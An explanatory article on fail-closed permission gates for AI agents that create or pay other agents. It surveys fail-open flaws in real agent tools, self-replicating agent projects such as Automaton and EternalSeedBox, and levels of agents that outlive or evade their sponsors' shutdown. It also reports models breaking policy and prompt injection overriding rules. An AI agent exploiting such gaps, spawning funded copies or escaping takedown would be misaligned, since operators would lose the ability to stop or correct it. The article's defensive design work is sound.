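# Fail-closed governance gates for AI agents that create or fund other agents

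## What does it mean for a gate to fail closed?

A fail-closed governance gate is software that sits between an AI agent and whatever the agent can affect. It permits or refuses each action before it takes effect, and refuses whenever it cannot finish checking. The idea comes from 1970s computer security, when engineers wanted many people to share one machine without having to trust all of them. Developers now apply it to AI agents, including those that can create and fund other agents.

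An agent here is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model reads the current state of a task and proposes a next step, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, contrast this with conventional software, where fixed code determines what happens next. An agent may stay active for days or weeks, choosing its tools and revising its plans. It acts on the world through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and its parameters, to do something outside the model, such as sending an email or paying an invoice.

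### A helper and $20

Suppose the owner of a small bookshop has an agent that manages her stock, and she lets it spend $100 a month. The agent needs prices for 400 second-hand titles. Through a tool call, it asks to start a second agent to look them up and to give that agent $20 for a paid price database.

Spawning an agent means creating and starting it. Here the stock agent is the parent and the price-finder is the child. The same terms apply when one agent funds another that already exists. Each agent has a grant, the record of what it may do, for how long and within what scope. The stock agent's grant is a root grant because a human issued it and no other grant is above it. If the price-finder starts, it will need its own grant, which will let it look up prices until this evening and spend no more than $20.

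The gate receives the tool call before it is executed. It checks the request against a rule set written by the owner or her software supplier ("the stock agent may have one helper at a time", "no helper may receive more than $25"), and then either passes the request on or refuses it. The model can request a helper but cannot start one. Sharma and Shah describe model outputs under such an arrangement as "proposals rather than commands". A gate can err by allowing what the rules forbid (a wrong permit) or by refusing what they allow (a false denial).

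### Default deny and fail-closed

Perhaps the owner never thought about helpers, and no rule mentions them. A gate with default deny refuses the request, because it refuses any action that no rule explicitly permits. Or perhaps the rules cover helpers perfectly well, but the gate has to look up how much of the $100 remains and the ledger does not answer. A fail-closed gate refuses in that case too, and a fail-open gate lets the request through. Default deny deals with a gap in the rules while the gate is working. Fail-closed deals with a fault in the gate, however good the rules are. A system can have either without the other:

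| | The check breaks, and the gate refuses (fail-closed) | The check breaks, and the gate permits (fail-open) |
|---|---|---|
| **No rule matches, and the gate refuses (default deny)** | No rule on helpers: no helper. Ledger down: no helper. | No rule on helpers: no helper. Ledger down: the helper starts with $20. |
| **No rule matches, and the gate permits (default allow)** | No rule on helpers: the helper starts. Ledger down: no helper. | The helper starts in both cases. |

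The top right cell is the easiest to misjudge. The rule set looks strict, but the weakness is in error-handling code that reviewers of the rules have no reason to open.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats denying by default and failing secure as separate security controls. The first, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception*, requires operators to block all network traffic at a boundary except what they have approved. The second, which appears in Tenable's *Fail Secure*, requires that a failure of the firewall itself not let outside information in or release anything without authorization. CSF Tools lists deny by default for NIST's moderate and high baselines, whereas Open Security Architecture tags the fail-secure control "High" only. Going by these listings, a firewall that denies by default but fails open could satisfy the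 moderate baseline, as far as these two controls are concerned.

In a draft authorization standard from OASIS, an industry standards body, the decision component can return Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no rule covers the request) or Indeterminate (the evaluation could not reach an answer). Another component then acts on the result. Default deny means treating NotApplicable as a refusal, and fail-closed means treating Indeterminate as one. A gate with both properties carries out the action if and only if the result is Permit.

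Languages for writing rules differ on whether to allow or deny an action that no rule covers. *Tether* (2026) explains that Cedar and Dogwood deny by default, so someone who forbids one particular upload must also write rules permitting the uploads she wants. The sample rule in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) instead blocks an action if it sends data outside, contains a secret and has a tainted origin. On its own, such a rule does not block actions its writer failed to anticipate.

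Writers use "fail closed" and "deny by default" inconsistently. Sharma and Shah's policy layer "denies by default where ambiguous", but they count incomplete data and conflicting rules as ambiguity, so it is largely fail-closed under the definitions here. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) uses "fail closed" for cases where several checks disagree and the strictest verdict wins. The guidelines in Awesome Copilot's *Agent Safety* separate the two ideas more clearly, using "fail closed" for a check that errors or is ambiguous and covering the list of tools an agent may use in a separate item.

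Fail-open code is common in real agents. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model, and compared the checks in the code with the checks each place needed. It found 146 cases of fail-open handling, spread over 30 of the 40 systems. The clearest is in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, which has an optional policy enforcer that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or does not parse, or if the request to the model fails, the code returns "allow". Five of the enforcer's six return paths end that way. Two later guards fail closed, refusing the call when a checker raises an error, but no error reaches them because the enforcer has already converted it into an ordinary approval.

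Weng and colleagues judged only 23 of the 146 cases technically exploitable, and in only one of them would the missing check itself have hindered an attacker. But most of the code they studied did not decide whether to create an agent or release money.

### Where the ideas come from

The usual citation for both ideas is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists eight design principles. One of them, "fail-safe defaults," is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credit it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They argue that some objects in a large system will always get too little thought, so lack of access is the safer default. Mistakes are also easier to detect under this rule. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in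 a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. If the bookshop owner forgets to permit helpers, she finds out by lunchtime because she has no prices, but if she forgets to forbid them, nothing prompts her to check.

Despite its name, then, the principle as Saltzer and Schroeder state it is default deny. The failures they discuss are errors of design and programming, and a ledger that times out is a different kind of event. They do add that the principle applies to the underlying implementation as well as to the outward appearance of a mechanism, and fail-closed behaviour follows quite naturally from that. A programmer can set the answer to "refuse" at the start and change it only after every check has succeeded, so that a crash halfway through leaves the refusal standing. The Gemini CLI enforcer works the other way round. (Mapping the later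 literature, Ruohonen (2024), in *SoK*, found that extensive discussion of safe defaults began only in the late 1990s, and that publications multiplied from about the mid-2010s, partly because of insecure internet-connected devices.)

Refusal is unsafe in some settings. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets people inside leave. A door that jammed shut in both directions would be a hazard. Failing closed suits the spawning and funding of agents because a refusal there usually causes only a delay.

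The gate itself has an older precursor in the "reference monitor", which Anderson (1972) proposed in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Anderson's panel worried about malicious users who already had legitimate access and could program the machine. Operating systems of the day ran to more than 100,000 instructions, much of that code had unrestricted access to memory, and Anderson saw no practical way to validate all of it. He proposed to concentrate the checking in one component, the reference monitor, which compares every reference a running program makes to data, devices or other programs with what that program's user may access.

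Anderson set three requirements for any implementation. It must be tamper-proof, because nobody can vouch for a check that others can alter. It must always be invoked, with no exemption even for the operating system. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test, which he equated with being able to prove it correct.

These three requirements carry over to agents with little change. An agent that can write and run code is in much the same position as Anderson's inside user, whether it goes wrong through its own error or through prompt injection (text placed where an agent will read it, in order to change what the agent does). *Causality Laundering* (2026) applies the requirements to ARM, a gate on tool calls. ARM is the only route between the model and its tools, it runs in a separate process that the agent cannot modify, and its four layers of checks follow deterministic rules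 (the same input always gives the same answer) that engineers can test one by one. The first of these properties depends on deployment. If an operator leaves a second path to the tools open, calls made through that path go unchecked, even if the gate itself works correctly.

Anderson's list contains no requirement for what happens when the monitor breaks. "Always invoked" arguably implies one, because a gate that lets requests through during an outage is not being invoked in any useful sense.

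### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a gate

If the bookshop owner set the limit of $25 per helper only in the agent's instructions, the payment tool could not enforce it, because the tool has no access to those instructions. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes the general problem, which is that the policy is in a document the model is supposed to follow, while the tool executes any well-formed call. The payment tool would therefore execute a request for $250 just as it would a request for $20. Compliance depends on the model applying every relevant rule before every action, and no error appears when it does not.

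Models break policy often enough for this to matter. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that an undefended agent running on a 26-billion-parameter model broke its domain's policy in 36.8% of the tool calls that changed something, even under the more permissive of two readings of the policy.

Weng and colleagues rank safeguards by what can break them. A prompt-only constraint fails whenever the model errs or injected text overrides it. A code-checked constraint fails only if the check has a bug. A capability-bound constraint does not fail, because the agent lacks the means to violate it. For example, an agent with no payment tool cannot fund other agents. In the 40 systems, 67% of the constraints placed in prompts had no code checking them, and only 25% of the constraints that called for a capability boundary had one.

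Training a model to refuse harmful requests provides useful protection. Weng and colleagues tried to trigger 60 exploitable weaknesses, nearly all against a live model. Twenty-two never triggered, and in 15 of those the model, or a safety filter in the service that ran it, had declined to produce the harmful output. But this protection depends on the model, so an operator who switches models changes it without changing any code. A written refusal also doesn't stop the surrounding program from acting. The coding agent Codewhale ran code that it found in model replies and had no approval step. In one test the model refused, but its refusal mentioned the marker that the program used to recognise code, and the program executed two fragments of the explanation.

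A check counts as a gate only if it sits outside the model and its verdict controls what happens. Skyvern, an agent that operates web browsers, meets only the first condition. Its policy engine denied the click in every test run, but the code that performs clicks never read the decision. In *Agenra* (2026), the agent may request actions but may not change the policy or issue approvals. The gate in *NOMOS* also ignores the model's own account of events and relies on tool results and what users have written, so if the stock agent claims that the owner agreed to the $20, the claim doesn't affect the verdict.

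A second model acting as judge, as in Gemini CLI, is a harder case. It sits outside the agent and can block an action, but nobody can analyse it in the way Anderson's third requirement demands. Sharma and Shah let such classifiers supply information but keep them out of the trusted core and leave enforcement to deterministic code. *ConfGuard* (2026) calls a deterministic policy outside the model "the dominant defense pattern".

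An external gate still cannot enforce a requirement missing from its policy, as *Agenra* explicitly says of monitors. Default deny partly addresses this by blocking actions that no rule permits, but it doesn't block actions permitted by a rule that is too broad, such as one that lets the stock agent fund helpers without specifying an amount.

### Why creating and funding agents is different

Wrongly permitting an email results in one bad email, but wrongly permitting a helper creates a new actor that reads, plans and makes its own requests, possibly for more helpers, so one wrong permit can lead to many. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "propagation" for cases where someone who has received access authorizes someone else. They showed that to find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever read file X, one must check O'Hara's present permissions, whether O'Hara can change who may read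 the file, whether O'Hara can change who may change that, and so on. For an agent that can spawn other agents, the equivalent question covers everything its possible children could do.

The gate can check a payment, but it may not be able to monitor what happens as a result. The $20 may buy price data, or it may rent a server running software that never sends its requests through the owner's gate.

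People are also less likely to notice. Weng and colleagues found that 73% of the model outputs that steered a program or ran as code never reached a person, and that hand-offs between models formed chains of up to 12 steps.

All this makes failing open more harmful. Suppose the bookshop's ledger is down for an hour. A fail-open gate on emails would let through an hour's worth of unchecked emails. A fail-open gate on spawning would let the helper start and then let through whatever it requested during that hour, including more helpers and more payments, with no ledger to record how much of the $100 had been spent. With a fail-closed gate, the owner would have to wait an hour for her prices.

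## Which agents already create or pay for other agents, and what limits them?

Most agents that start other agents do so at someone else's expense. The bookshop owner rents the computer that her stock agent and its price-finder run on, pays the model's bill and provides every password. If she closes the program, both agents stop. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call such agents "sponsor-bound" and write that ending one is trivial because the sponsor can shut down the process or revoke its credentials.

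A few projects have tried to do without the sponsor. Conway Research's *Automaton*, released in February 2026, is an open-source template for an agent that pays for its own computing and funds child agents. Spore.fun, an experiment begun in 2024, let agents reproduce when a cryptocurrency they had issued became valuable enough. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes EternalSeedBox, a fleet of file-sharing servers that rent more servers. EternalSeedBox runs on a fixed program without a language model, but it is the best documented of the three.

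All three use cryptocurrency wallets. A wallet is essentially a secret key, and anyone who has the key can spend the money, so software that could never pass a bank's identity checks can still use one.

| | Who holds the keys? | Who pays? | What does a child receive? | What could stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sub-agent inside a company** | The operator | The operator | Whatever access and allowance the operator's software passes on | The operator |
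| **Automaton** | Each agent | The creator at first, then the agent from its earnings | A server, a funded wallet, an opening instruction and a copy of the constitution | An empty wallet, or Conway, which runs the servers |
| **Spore.fun** | Each agent | People who buy the agent's token | Its parent's traits with mutations, and a purpose chosen by vote | Failure in the market, or Phala, which runs the servers |
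| **EternalSeedBox** | Each server | The person who starts the first server, then users | A rented server and 40% of the Bitcoin its parent has left | An empty wallet, the server seller, or anyone who can change the shared code |

### Automaton's written limits and its real ones

On its first run, an Automaton generates a wallet, gets an access key for Conway's services and starts on a "genesis prompt", the opening instruction from its creator. It has a Linux machine and a command line, and it can make payments. OpenClaw, a popular agent framework, had already made it common for agents to wake at set intervals and look for work. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) points out that each waking costs the owner money. Conway wanted the agent to pay that cost itself.

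A well-funded Automaton uses the best models available. As its money runs down, it switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks, then cuts back to a minimum while "seeking any path to revenue". It stops when its balance reaches zero. A successful Automaton creates a child agent by renting another machine, putting money in a new wallet and writing the child's genesis prompt. The child must then earn its own money. The project's public description, its README, gives no limit on the number of children or the amount each receives, and includes no approval step before a child is created.

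It does include a constitution of three ranked laws, which every child inherits: never harm, earn your existence through honest work, and never deceive. The first law contains something close to a fail-closed rule: "When uncertain whether an action causes harm, do not act." But the model itself judges whether it is uncertain, so the rule is an instruction rather than a gate. The rule can also conflict with the instruction to seek any path to revenue when honest work has failed to pay.

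An Automaton may rewrite its own source code while running, though not the constitution. Anderson's first requirement for a reference monitor was that nobody it constrains can alter it. The README lists the constitution and "core laws" as protected files, but not the code that blocks edits to those files or the code that shows the laws to the model. If the agent can change either, the laws could stop having any effect even though their text is unchanged. Because the project is open source, anyone can also copy it and write different laws before starting an agent. The remaining controls are a log of every modification, the creator's right to audit it, and a limit on how fast the agent can modify itself. The three functions listed for the creator's command-line tool are showing status, showing logs and adding funds, none of which stops the agent.

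Whoever runs the servers controls the limits that don't depend on the agent's cooperation. Conway can refuse to serve an Automaton that hasn't paid, and presumably can shut down one that has. But requiring payment only tests whether an agent has money, so an agent that paid with the proceeds of fraud would still meet the requirement.

How much of this has happened is unclear. Conway Research calls Automaton the first AI that can earn its own existence, but the README gives no figures for its earnings or the number of child agents. Christopher wrote in the week of the launch that nobody had yet verified whether Conway's cloud service works at a meaningful scale.

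Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected within days. Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) reports that he called the direction "wrong". Christopher says Buterin complained that such agents lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI, so that a person sees the results of a decision later and has less chance to correct it. Buterin wanted Ethereum to supply guardrails, including limits on access to money. Nader Dabit, a software executive, replied that crypto has always advanced through people building odd things before anyone understood their importance. His argument supports permitting the experiment but doesn't answer the complaint about oversight. Christopher wanted more experiments of this kind in controlled settings, which seems compatible with both men's positions.

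### Spore.fun and the price of a token

Self-replicating software with its own money predates current AI agents. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a program that its developers ran in 2022 on an Ethereum test network, where the coins are worthless. Spore.fun later combined self-replication with language models and real buyers.

Marvin Tong of the Phala Network, which rents out secure servers, developed the experiment. Each agent issued a token on a public market. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent could have two children once its token's "fully diluted valuation" (the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens that will ever exist) reached $500,000. If there are a billion tokens and somebody pays $0.0005 for one, the valuation is $500,000, even if hardly any money has changed hands. The valuation is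 therefore a poor guide to whether the agent could pay for two more servers.

People who held the parent's token also voted on what its children would be like and what they would be for. This was a kind of approval step, which seems at odds with Phala's claim that its agents evolve without human intervention. The voters had a financial interest in the result. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studies Spore.fun as an experiment in evolution outside the laboratory, where earlier closed simulations had mostly stopped producing anything new after an initial burst. On that reading, the buyers and voters are part of the environment, and an agent that persuades them to buy has adapted well.

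Phala ran the agents in trusted execution environments, areas of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter. Such hardware can keep a wallet key from the host, but the host can still cut the power. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this generation also depended on issuing tokens for income and could lose that income if a platform changed its policy.

### EternalSeedBox in simulation

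Each EternalSeedBox server shares Creative Commons videos, has a Bitcoin wallet and runs the same decision procedure every 12 hours. If its rent is paid for less than two more days, it sends its money to the richest other server and lets the lease lapse. If it has less than 30 days left, it extends the lease. If it can afford a child server, it creates one.

A server creates a child only if it could still cover more than 60 × (1 + *c*) days of rent after paying for the child. Here *c* is a "caution" value between 0.35 and 0.9 that each child inherits with a small random change. With *c* at 0.5, the parent must have enough left for more than 90 days. The child then gets 40% of the parent's remaining Bitcoin. This is a lent budget, meaning an allowance subtracted from the parent's own, so creating children adds no new spending power. But there is no gate, because the rule is part of the parent's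 own program and nothing outside the parent checks the request.

Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the real server code against a private copy of the Bitcoin network and a mock server provider. In the first run, they gave one server €10,000 and no income. The fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, added no more, and had no servers left by day 153. Each new server took a share of the original money and brought in none. At €98 per server per month, €10,000 covers about 102 server-months, or roughly three months for each of the 33, which matches the median lifespan of 90 days.

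In the second run, the servers received simulated income for 510 days, and there were 268 births and 190 deaths. Because the researchers' workstation could handle only about 60 servers, they suspended all income whenever the fleet reached 60 and restored it at 40. The fleet kept growing after each suspension and peaked at about 70 to 83 servers, presumably because the servers still had savings to spend on child servers. An operator who cuts off the money should expect a similar delay, whereas a gate that blocked new servers would have held the number at 60.

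During the periods of income, less cautious servers had about 50% more children per day than cautious ones. Dogariu and Pouwelse had expected cautious servers to survive better when income stopped, but those servers died slightly faster, and the two concluded that selection favours low caution. The make-up of the fleet doesn't clearly support this, since by day 450 the most cautious band held 43% of the live servers and the least cautious 40%. The difference in birth rates is still concerning, because if each parent can vary a safety margin and pass it on, the parents with the thinnest margins may leave the most descendants. Here the fixed floor of 0.35 limited how thin the margin could get.

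The simulation shows that software can buy, fund and start a child agent with no person involved. It provides little evidence about whether such a fleet could support itself, because no real user paid for anything. The researchers also set the income at ten times the rent, partly to make up for a test network that lost about half the payments.

The fleet is also less independent than the paper's claim that it runs "without a human operator" suggests. Every server checks a shared code repository once a minute and installs whatever it finds there without verifying who signed it, so anyone who can publish to that repository controls the whole fleet. Dogariu and Pouwelse list this among the risks they accept for now, and plan to replace this update mechanism with a vote on each change. Until then, the developers, or anyone who steals their password, can use the repository to shut the fleet down.

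One of the other accepted risks is a small example of failing open, in which a server makes an irreversible payment because information is missing. The server keeps its list of live peers in memory, so a restart erases the list. If its lease is about to end, the server may find the list empty, treat the others as dead and send its money to the human operator's backup wallet. Normally it would have more than a day of lease left, and live servers announce themselves at least hourly, so it could wait for its next decision, which it makes every 12 hours, with little risk.

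### Two conditions for outliving a sponsor

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as one that keeps itself running by acquiring its own resources, without ongoing human involvement. They place agents on four levels, with the sponsor-bound agent at Level 1. At Level 2, an agent earns enough to cover its costs but still runs on one host, so shutting down that host stops it however much money it has. At Level 3, it can start copies of itself elsewhere, so losing one machine doesn't stop it. At Level 4, it also rewrites its own methods and code as platforms try to block it.

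To reach Level 2, an agent's expected revenue over a given period must at least cover its model calls, paid tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model, MiniMax M2.5, whose makers put its running cost at about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. An agent with both figures would have about $32 left for its server and all other expenses. But the figures come from different systems, and the earnings figure comes from a LinkedIn post, so they show at most that breaking even is no longer absurd. In contrast, Qu and colleagues cite a benchmark of complete freelance projects on which a leading agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. That result dates from 2025, and newer agents have probably improved on it.

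Reports of agents earning money in crypto deserve particular caution. The Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a group of university and industry researchers, looked at more than 1,900 agent projects and found that most platforms showed no clear evidence of agents trading on their own, according to The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous On-Chain Trading*. The platforms' tokens still had a combined value of over $3 billion. Token holders as a group lost $191.7 million, while the top 1% took 81.4% of the gains. Spore.fun required only a high token price for reproduction, and a token can evidently reach a high price without much activity behind it.

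In June 2026 IC3 also published a broader survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026). According to the announcement from the University of Bern (2026), where two of the contributors work, few studies have measured whether decentralising AI lowers anyone's costs. The cost side of the income condition is therefore uncertain for agents that rent outside the ordinary clouds. Ari Juels, one of the survey's editors, calls crypto a "hard" technology with unambiguous results and AI a "soft" one that nobody fully understands, and says that combining them naively "can be like soldering Jell-O". For example, if an agent has a wallet, the payment network will carry out any correctly signed payment, however poor the model's reason for making it.

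Level 3 requires agents to start new copies faster than others can take them down. Suppose each agent in a family starts a child every 30 days on average. If each survives 20 days before somebody removes it, the family shrinks. If each survives 60 days, the family tends to grow, though it may still die out early by chance. In the standard mathematical model of births and deaths, where each agent's fate is independent and the rates stay constant, a family of *n* agents then dies out with probability (takedown rate ÷ spawn rate)ⁿ. When spawning is twice as fast as takedown, a family of one agent has a 50% chance of dying out, but a family of ten has a chance of about one in a thousand. Such a family is therefore far easier to stop while it is small. A gate that refuses spawns lowers the spawn rate, and the power to shut down running agents raises the takedown rate.

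Takedowns are rarely independent in practice, because a system's agents usually share one provider. Automatons run on Conway's cloud, Spore.fun's agents ran on Phala's servers, and EternalSeedBox rents through one marketplace. A single company could close every account in a day, and no plausible rate of spawning would make up for that. Qu and colleagues reply that agents could spread across several sellers and countries, so central control would make them rarer but not impossible. In April 2026, though, they accepted that no fully self-sovereign agent yet existed, partly because it is difficult for agents to earn enough to cover their running costs.

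### When the child has its own money

An operator who pays every bill can usually contain the damage from a wrong permit. If the bookshop's price-finder starts buying things it shouldn't, the owner can cancel its password or end the process. Its purchases also go through her accounts, so her gate can check each one. She loses that control if the stock agent sends the $20 to a wallet whose key only the price-finder holds.

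EternalSeedBox completely separates a parent's wallet from its children's. A parent generates its child's key, passes it on and deletes its own copy, so a thief who breaks into the parent can't empty the children's wallets. This is sensible security, but it also means the parent can never take the money back.

Qu and colleagues describe two alternatives that leave the developer with more control. In one, all the agents share a wallet, so the developer can stop them from reproducing by withdrawing the funds. In the other, each agent has a private wallet and pays part of its surplus into one it shares with the developer. They expect these arrangements to appear first, because developers want a share of the profits. However, Automaton and EternalSeedBox both started with independent wallets. Conway may have had less reason to mind giving up a share, since it sells the server time and gets paid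 whichever wallet the money comes from.

A wallet with a built-in spending limit would preserve some control after the transfer. Without one, the next parties able to refuse are the companies that sell the child its servers and model calls. Qu and colleagues suggest that these companies watch for unusual patterns of automated renting and ask for proof that a human is involved. A seller that did so would be running its own gate, but it would see only that a customer's payment had cleared, while the bookshop owner would know that the price-finder was supposed to be looking up second-hand books.

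## How does a gate decide on a single request?

When the bookshop owner's stock agent asks to start a price-finder with $20, the gate intercepts the request and puts it into a standard form. It then adds facts from the owner's records, evaluates the rules and approves that exact action. The server and payment tools carry it out, and the gate records the result. Sharma and Shah describe a similar sequence, in which the system checks format, policy, risk and budget, runs the tool with the least access it needs, and then checks the tool's output.

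### Intercepting the request

A gate can only refuse requests that reach it. In Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines, an operator can register an "admission webhook", an outside service that accepts or rejects requests to create or change things. The operator specifies which requests go to the webhook. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* warns that if this selection depends on labels attached to the thing being created, users can skip the webhook by setting the labels. A webhook registered for one version of an interface could also miss the same change requested through another version, so by default Kubernetes sends it equivalent requests too. The bookshop should therefore select requests by their effect, sending the gate any call that starts an agent or moves money, whatever name or label the agent gives it.

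Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach "hooks", which are checks that run at set points in its work. According to Anthropic, a hook that runs before a tool call can block the call, but one that runs when a sub-agent starts can only display an error and cannot stop the sub-agent. A check meant to prevent a sub-agent from starting therefore has to run earlier, on the tool call that requests it.

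The gate then converts the request into a standard form, so that the gate and the tools read it the same way. If a request stated the amount twice, as $20 and as $250, the gate might read one figure and the payment tool the other. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a gate for company agents that refuses messages with duplicate fields, unknown fields or trailing data. It also refuses decimal fractions, which computers can round differently, so a $20 payment would appear as 2,000 cents. A fail-closed gate refuses any request it cannot parse instead of guessing what the agent meant.

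### Facts from the owner's own records

The stock agent's request is not evidence that the agent is allowed to have what it asks for. If the gate compared the requested $20 with a remaining budget supplied by the agent, the check would pass whenever that figure was high enough, even if it was wrong. A agent that isn't hostile could still supply a wrong figure, since it may be using yesterday's balance. He and Yu go further and assume an attacker may control everything the agent submits, and they give no weight to a field such as "approved=true" in a tool's output.

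The gate takes the agent's identity from the login system, the balance from the ledger, the number of helpers from the list of running agents, and any approval from the owner's own account. The records must also refer to the right thing. KedgeFlow distinguishes a resource from an earlier one with the same name, so an approval for last week's price-finder would not carry over to a new agent called "price-finder". Even a record that meets these conditions can be wrong because, as He and Yu point out, a signature shows who made a statement, not whether it is true.

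### True, false or unknown

Let *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ be the conditions that the rule set attaches to a request. The gate gives each one the value true, false or unknown, where unknown covers any source that errors, times out or returns something unreadable. The decision rule is:

permit if *n* ≥ 1 and every *c*ᵢ is true; otherwise refuse.

Requiring at least one condition (*n* ≥ 1) makes the gate deny requests by default. Without this requirement, the gate would approve a request that no rule covers, because "every condition is true" holds trivially when there are no conditions. Refusing a request when a condition is unknown makes the gate fail-closed.

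Conditions can be built from parts using "and", "or" and "not". The usual three-valued logic ranks the values false, unknown, true, from lowest to highest. "And" takes the lowest value among its parts and "or" takes the highest. "Not" swaps true and false but leaves unknown unchanged.

Programmers easily get "not" wrong. If the list of suspended agents is unreachable and the code treats it as empty, the condition "the stock agent is not suspended" comes out true when it should be unknown. A condition with "or" can be true even when part of it is unknown. For example, "the amount is $25 or less, or the owner has approved it" is true for $20 even when the record of approvals is down. Rules written this way produce fewer false denials without making the gate more permissive.

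The gate refuses a request whether a condition is false or unknown, but the agent and the owner need to know which it was. A request for $250 exceeds the limit and will still exceed it in an hour, but a request refused because the ledger was down may succeed later. In KedgeFlow, a violated requirement leads to a denial, and missing evidence leads to a request for more evidence. Neither outcome authorizes the agent to act. Kubernetes counts requests that a webhook rejected separately from those that failed because the webhook itself failed, so an operator can tell whether a rule or a fault in the gate was responsible.

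### When the budget service times out

Suppose the owner's rules attach four conditions to the stock agent's request, and the ledger stops responding.

| Condition | Where the gate looks | Ledger working | Ledger down |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request comes from the stock agent | Login system | True | True |
| No other helper is running | List of running agents | True | True |
| The helper would receive $25 or less | The request in standard form | True | True |
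| At least $20 of the monthly $100 remains | Ledger | True ($64 remains) | Unknown |
| Decision | | Permit | Refuse |

The ledger doesn't respond within two seconds, so the gate sets the fourth condition to unknown and refuses the request, giving "budget unavailable" as the reason. It doesn't use the $64 balance it read an hour ago, because the agent may have spent some of it since.

The program that called the gate also has a time limit. Kubernetes waits 10 seconds for a webhook by default, and the operator can set any limit from 1 to 30 seconds. If the webhook doesn't answer in time, Kubernetes rejects the request when `failurePolicy` is set to "Fail" and lets it continue when it is set to "Ignore". Under the default limit, a gate that waited 15 seconds for the ledger would send its refusal after Kubernetes had already applied this setting. Styra's *fail open mitigation*, a support page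 for a widely used rule engine, lists inefficient rules and look-ups to outside services among the causes of such timeouts. The gate's limit for each look-up should therefore be shorter than the caller's limit for the gate, and the caller must also refuse when the gate doesn't answer.

The default for `failurePolicy` in Kubernetes is "Fail", although an early design proposal, *dynamic admission control configuration*, made "Ignore" the default. Some add-ons still default to "Ignore". One is KEDA, a tool that adjusts how many copies of a program run. *Admission Webhooks*, a page in KEDA's version 2.13 documentation, tells operators to change the setting to "Fail" if they want validation every time.

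Claude Code's hooks mostly fail open. If a hook crashes, times out or cannot start, the action usually goes ahead, although a tool call must still pass the ordinary permission checks. A mistyped file name is enough to disable a hook. Exit code 2 blocks the action, but exit code 1, the conventional Unix signal for failure, normally doesn't. Hooks that run a command time out after ten minutes by default, so a stalled check can delay a tool call that long before it goes ahead. From version 2.1.295, users can set `onFailure` to "block" on hooks that run a command or contact a web address. Hooks that call a tool on a connected server don't have this option, and if the server isn't connected, the action continues. Anthropic describes the filter that decides which commands trigger a hook as "best-effort" and recommends the permission system for hard denials.

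### Approving one action, once

An agent might get one request approved and then try to use the approval for a different one. He and Yu prevent this with exact binding. Their system computes a fingerprint of the standard-form request and signs a permission containing it. Changing any part of the request changes the fingerprint. A separate component, the only one that holds the password for the target system, compares the permission with the request it receives and refuses if they don't match. An approval to pay the price-finder $20 therefore can't be used to pay it $200 or to pay someone else. The permission also names the caller, expires at a set time and refers to a single-use allowance. If two copies arrive at the same moment, a shared record changes from "unclaimed" to "claimed" in one indivisible step, so only one copy succeeds.

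Two requests made close together can break a limit even when each approval can be used only once. Suppose the full $100 remains and the stock agent makes two purchases of $60 within the same second. If the gate reads the balance for both before subtracting either, both pass and the agent spends $120. To prevent this, the ledger has to check that at least $60 remains and subtract it in a single step. He and Yu describe a related problem with a service that runs on three machines and needs at least two. Two agents each have a valid approval to take a different machine out of use, which would leave only one running. He and Yu's present design cannot stop both from proceeding, because it coordinates the uses of one allowance but not the combined effect of several.

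Sometimes the condition and the change are in different systems. He and Yu therefore grade actions by how closely the check and the change are joined. At Level A, the target system checks the condition and makes the change in one step. At Level B, something rechecks the condition just before sending the request, which leaves a short gap. At Level C, the system only observes the effect after the target has accepted the request. The bookshop's budget can reach Level A because the ledger belongs to the owner. KedgeFlow also rechecks that the policy and the permission are current just before sending a request, but it can't recall the request after a later revocation.

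Subtracting money during the check creates a smaller problem, because a request can pass the gate and still fail later, for example if the server company has no machines left. Kubernetes requires any webhook that changes outside records to have a separate process that later compares those records with what happened. The bookshop would need such a process to put the $20 back after a failed request.

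### When no reply comes back

Suppose the gate approves the $20 and the payment tool sends it, but the connection drops before a reply arrives. The payment may have gone through, or it may never have arrived. The gate can no longer refuse the payment, and sending it again could mean paying twice.

In He and Yu's design, the gate records the outcome as "Unknown", counts the allowance as used and doesn't repeat the action. For the bookshop, the ledger would count the $20 as spent. If the lost reply was about the new server, the gate would count the price-finder as running and block another helper, because the owner allows only one. Both assumptions may be wrong, but they can't take the shop over its limits.

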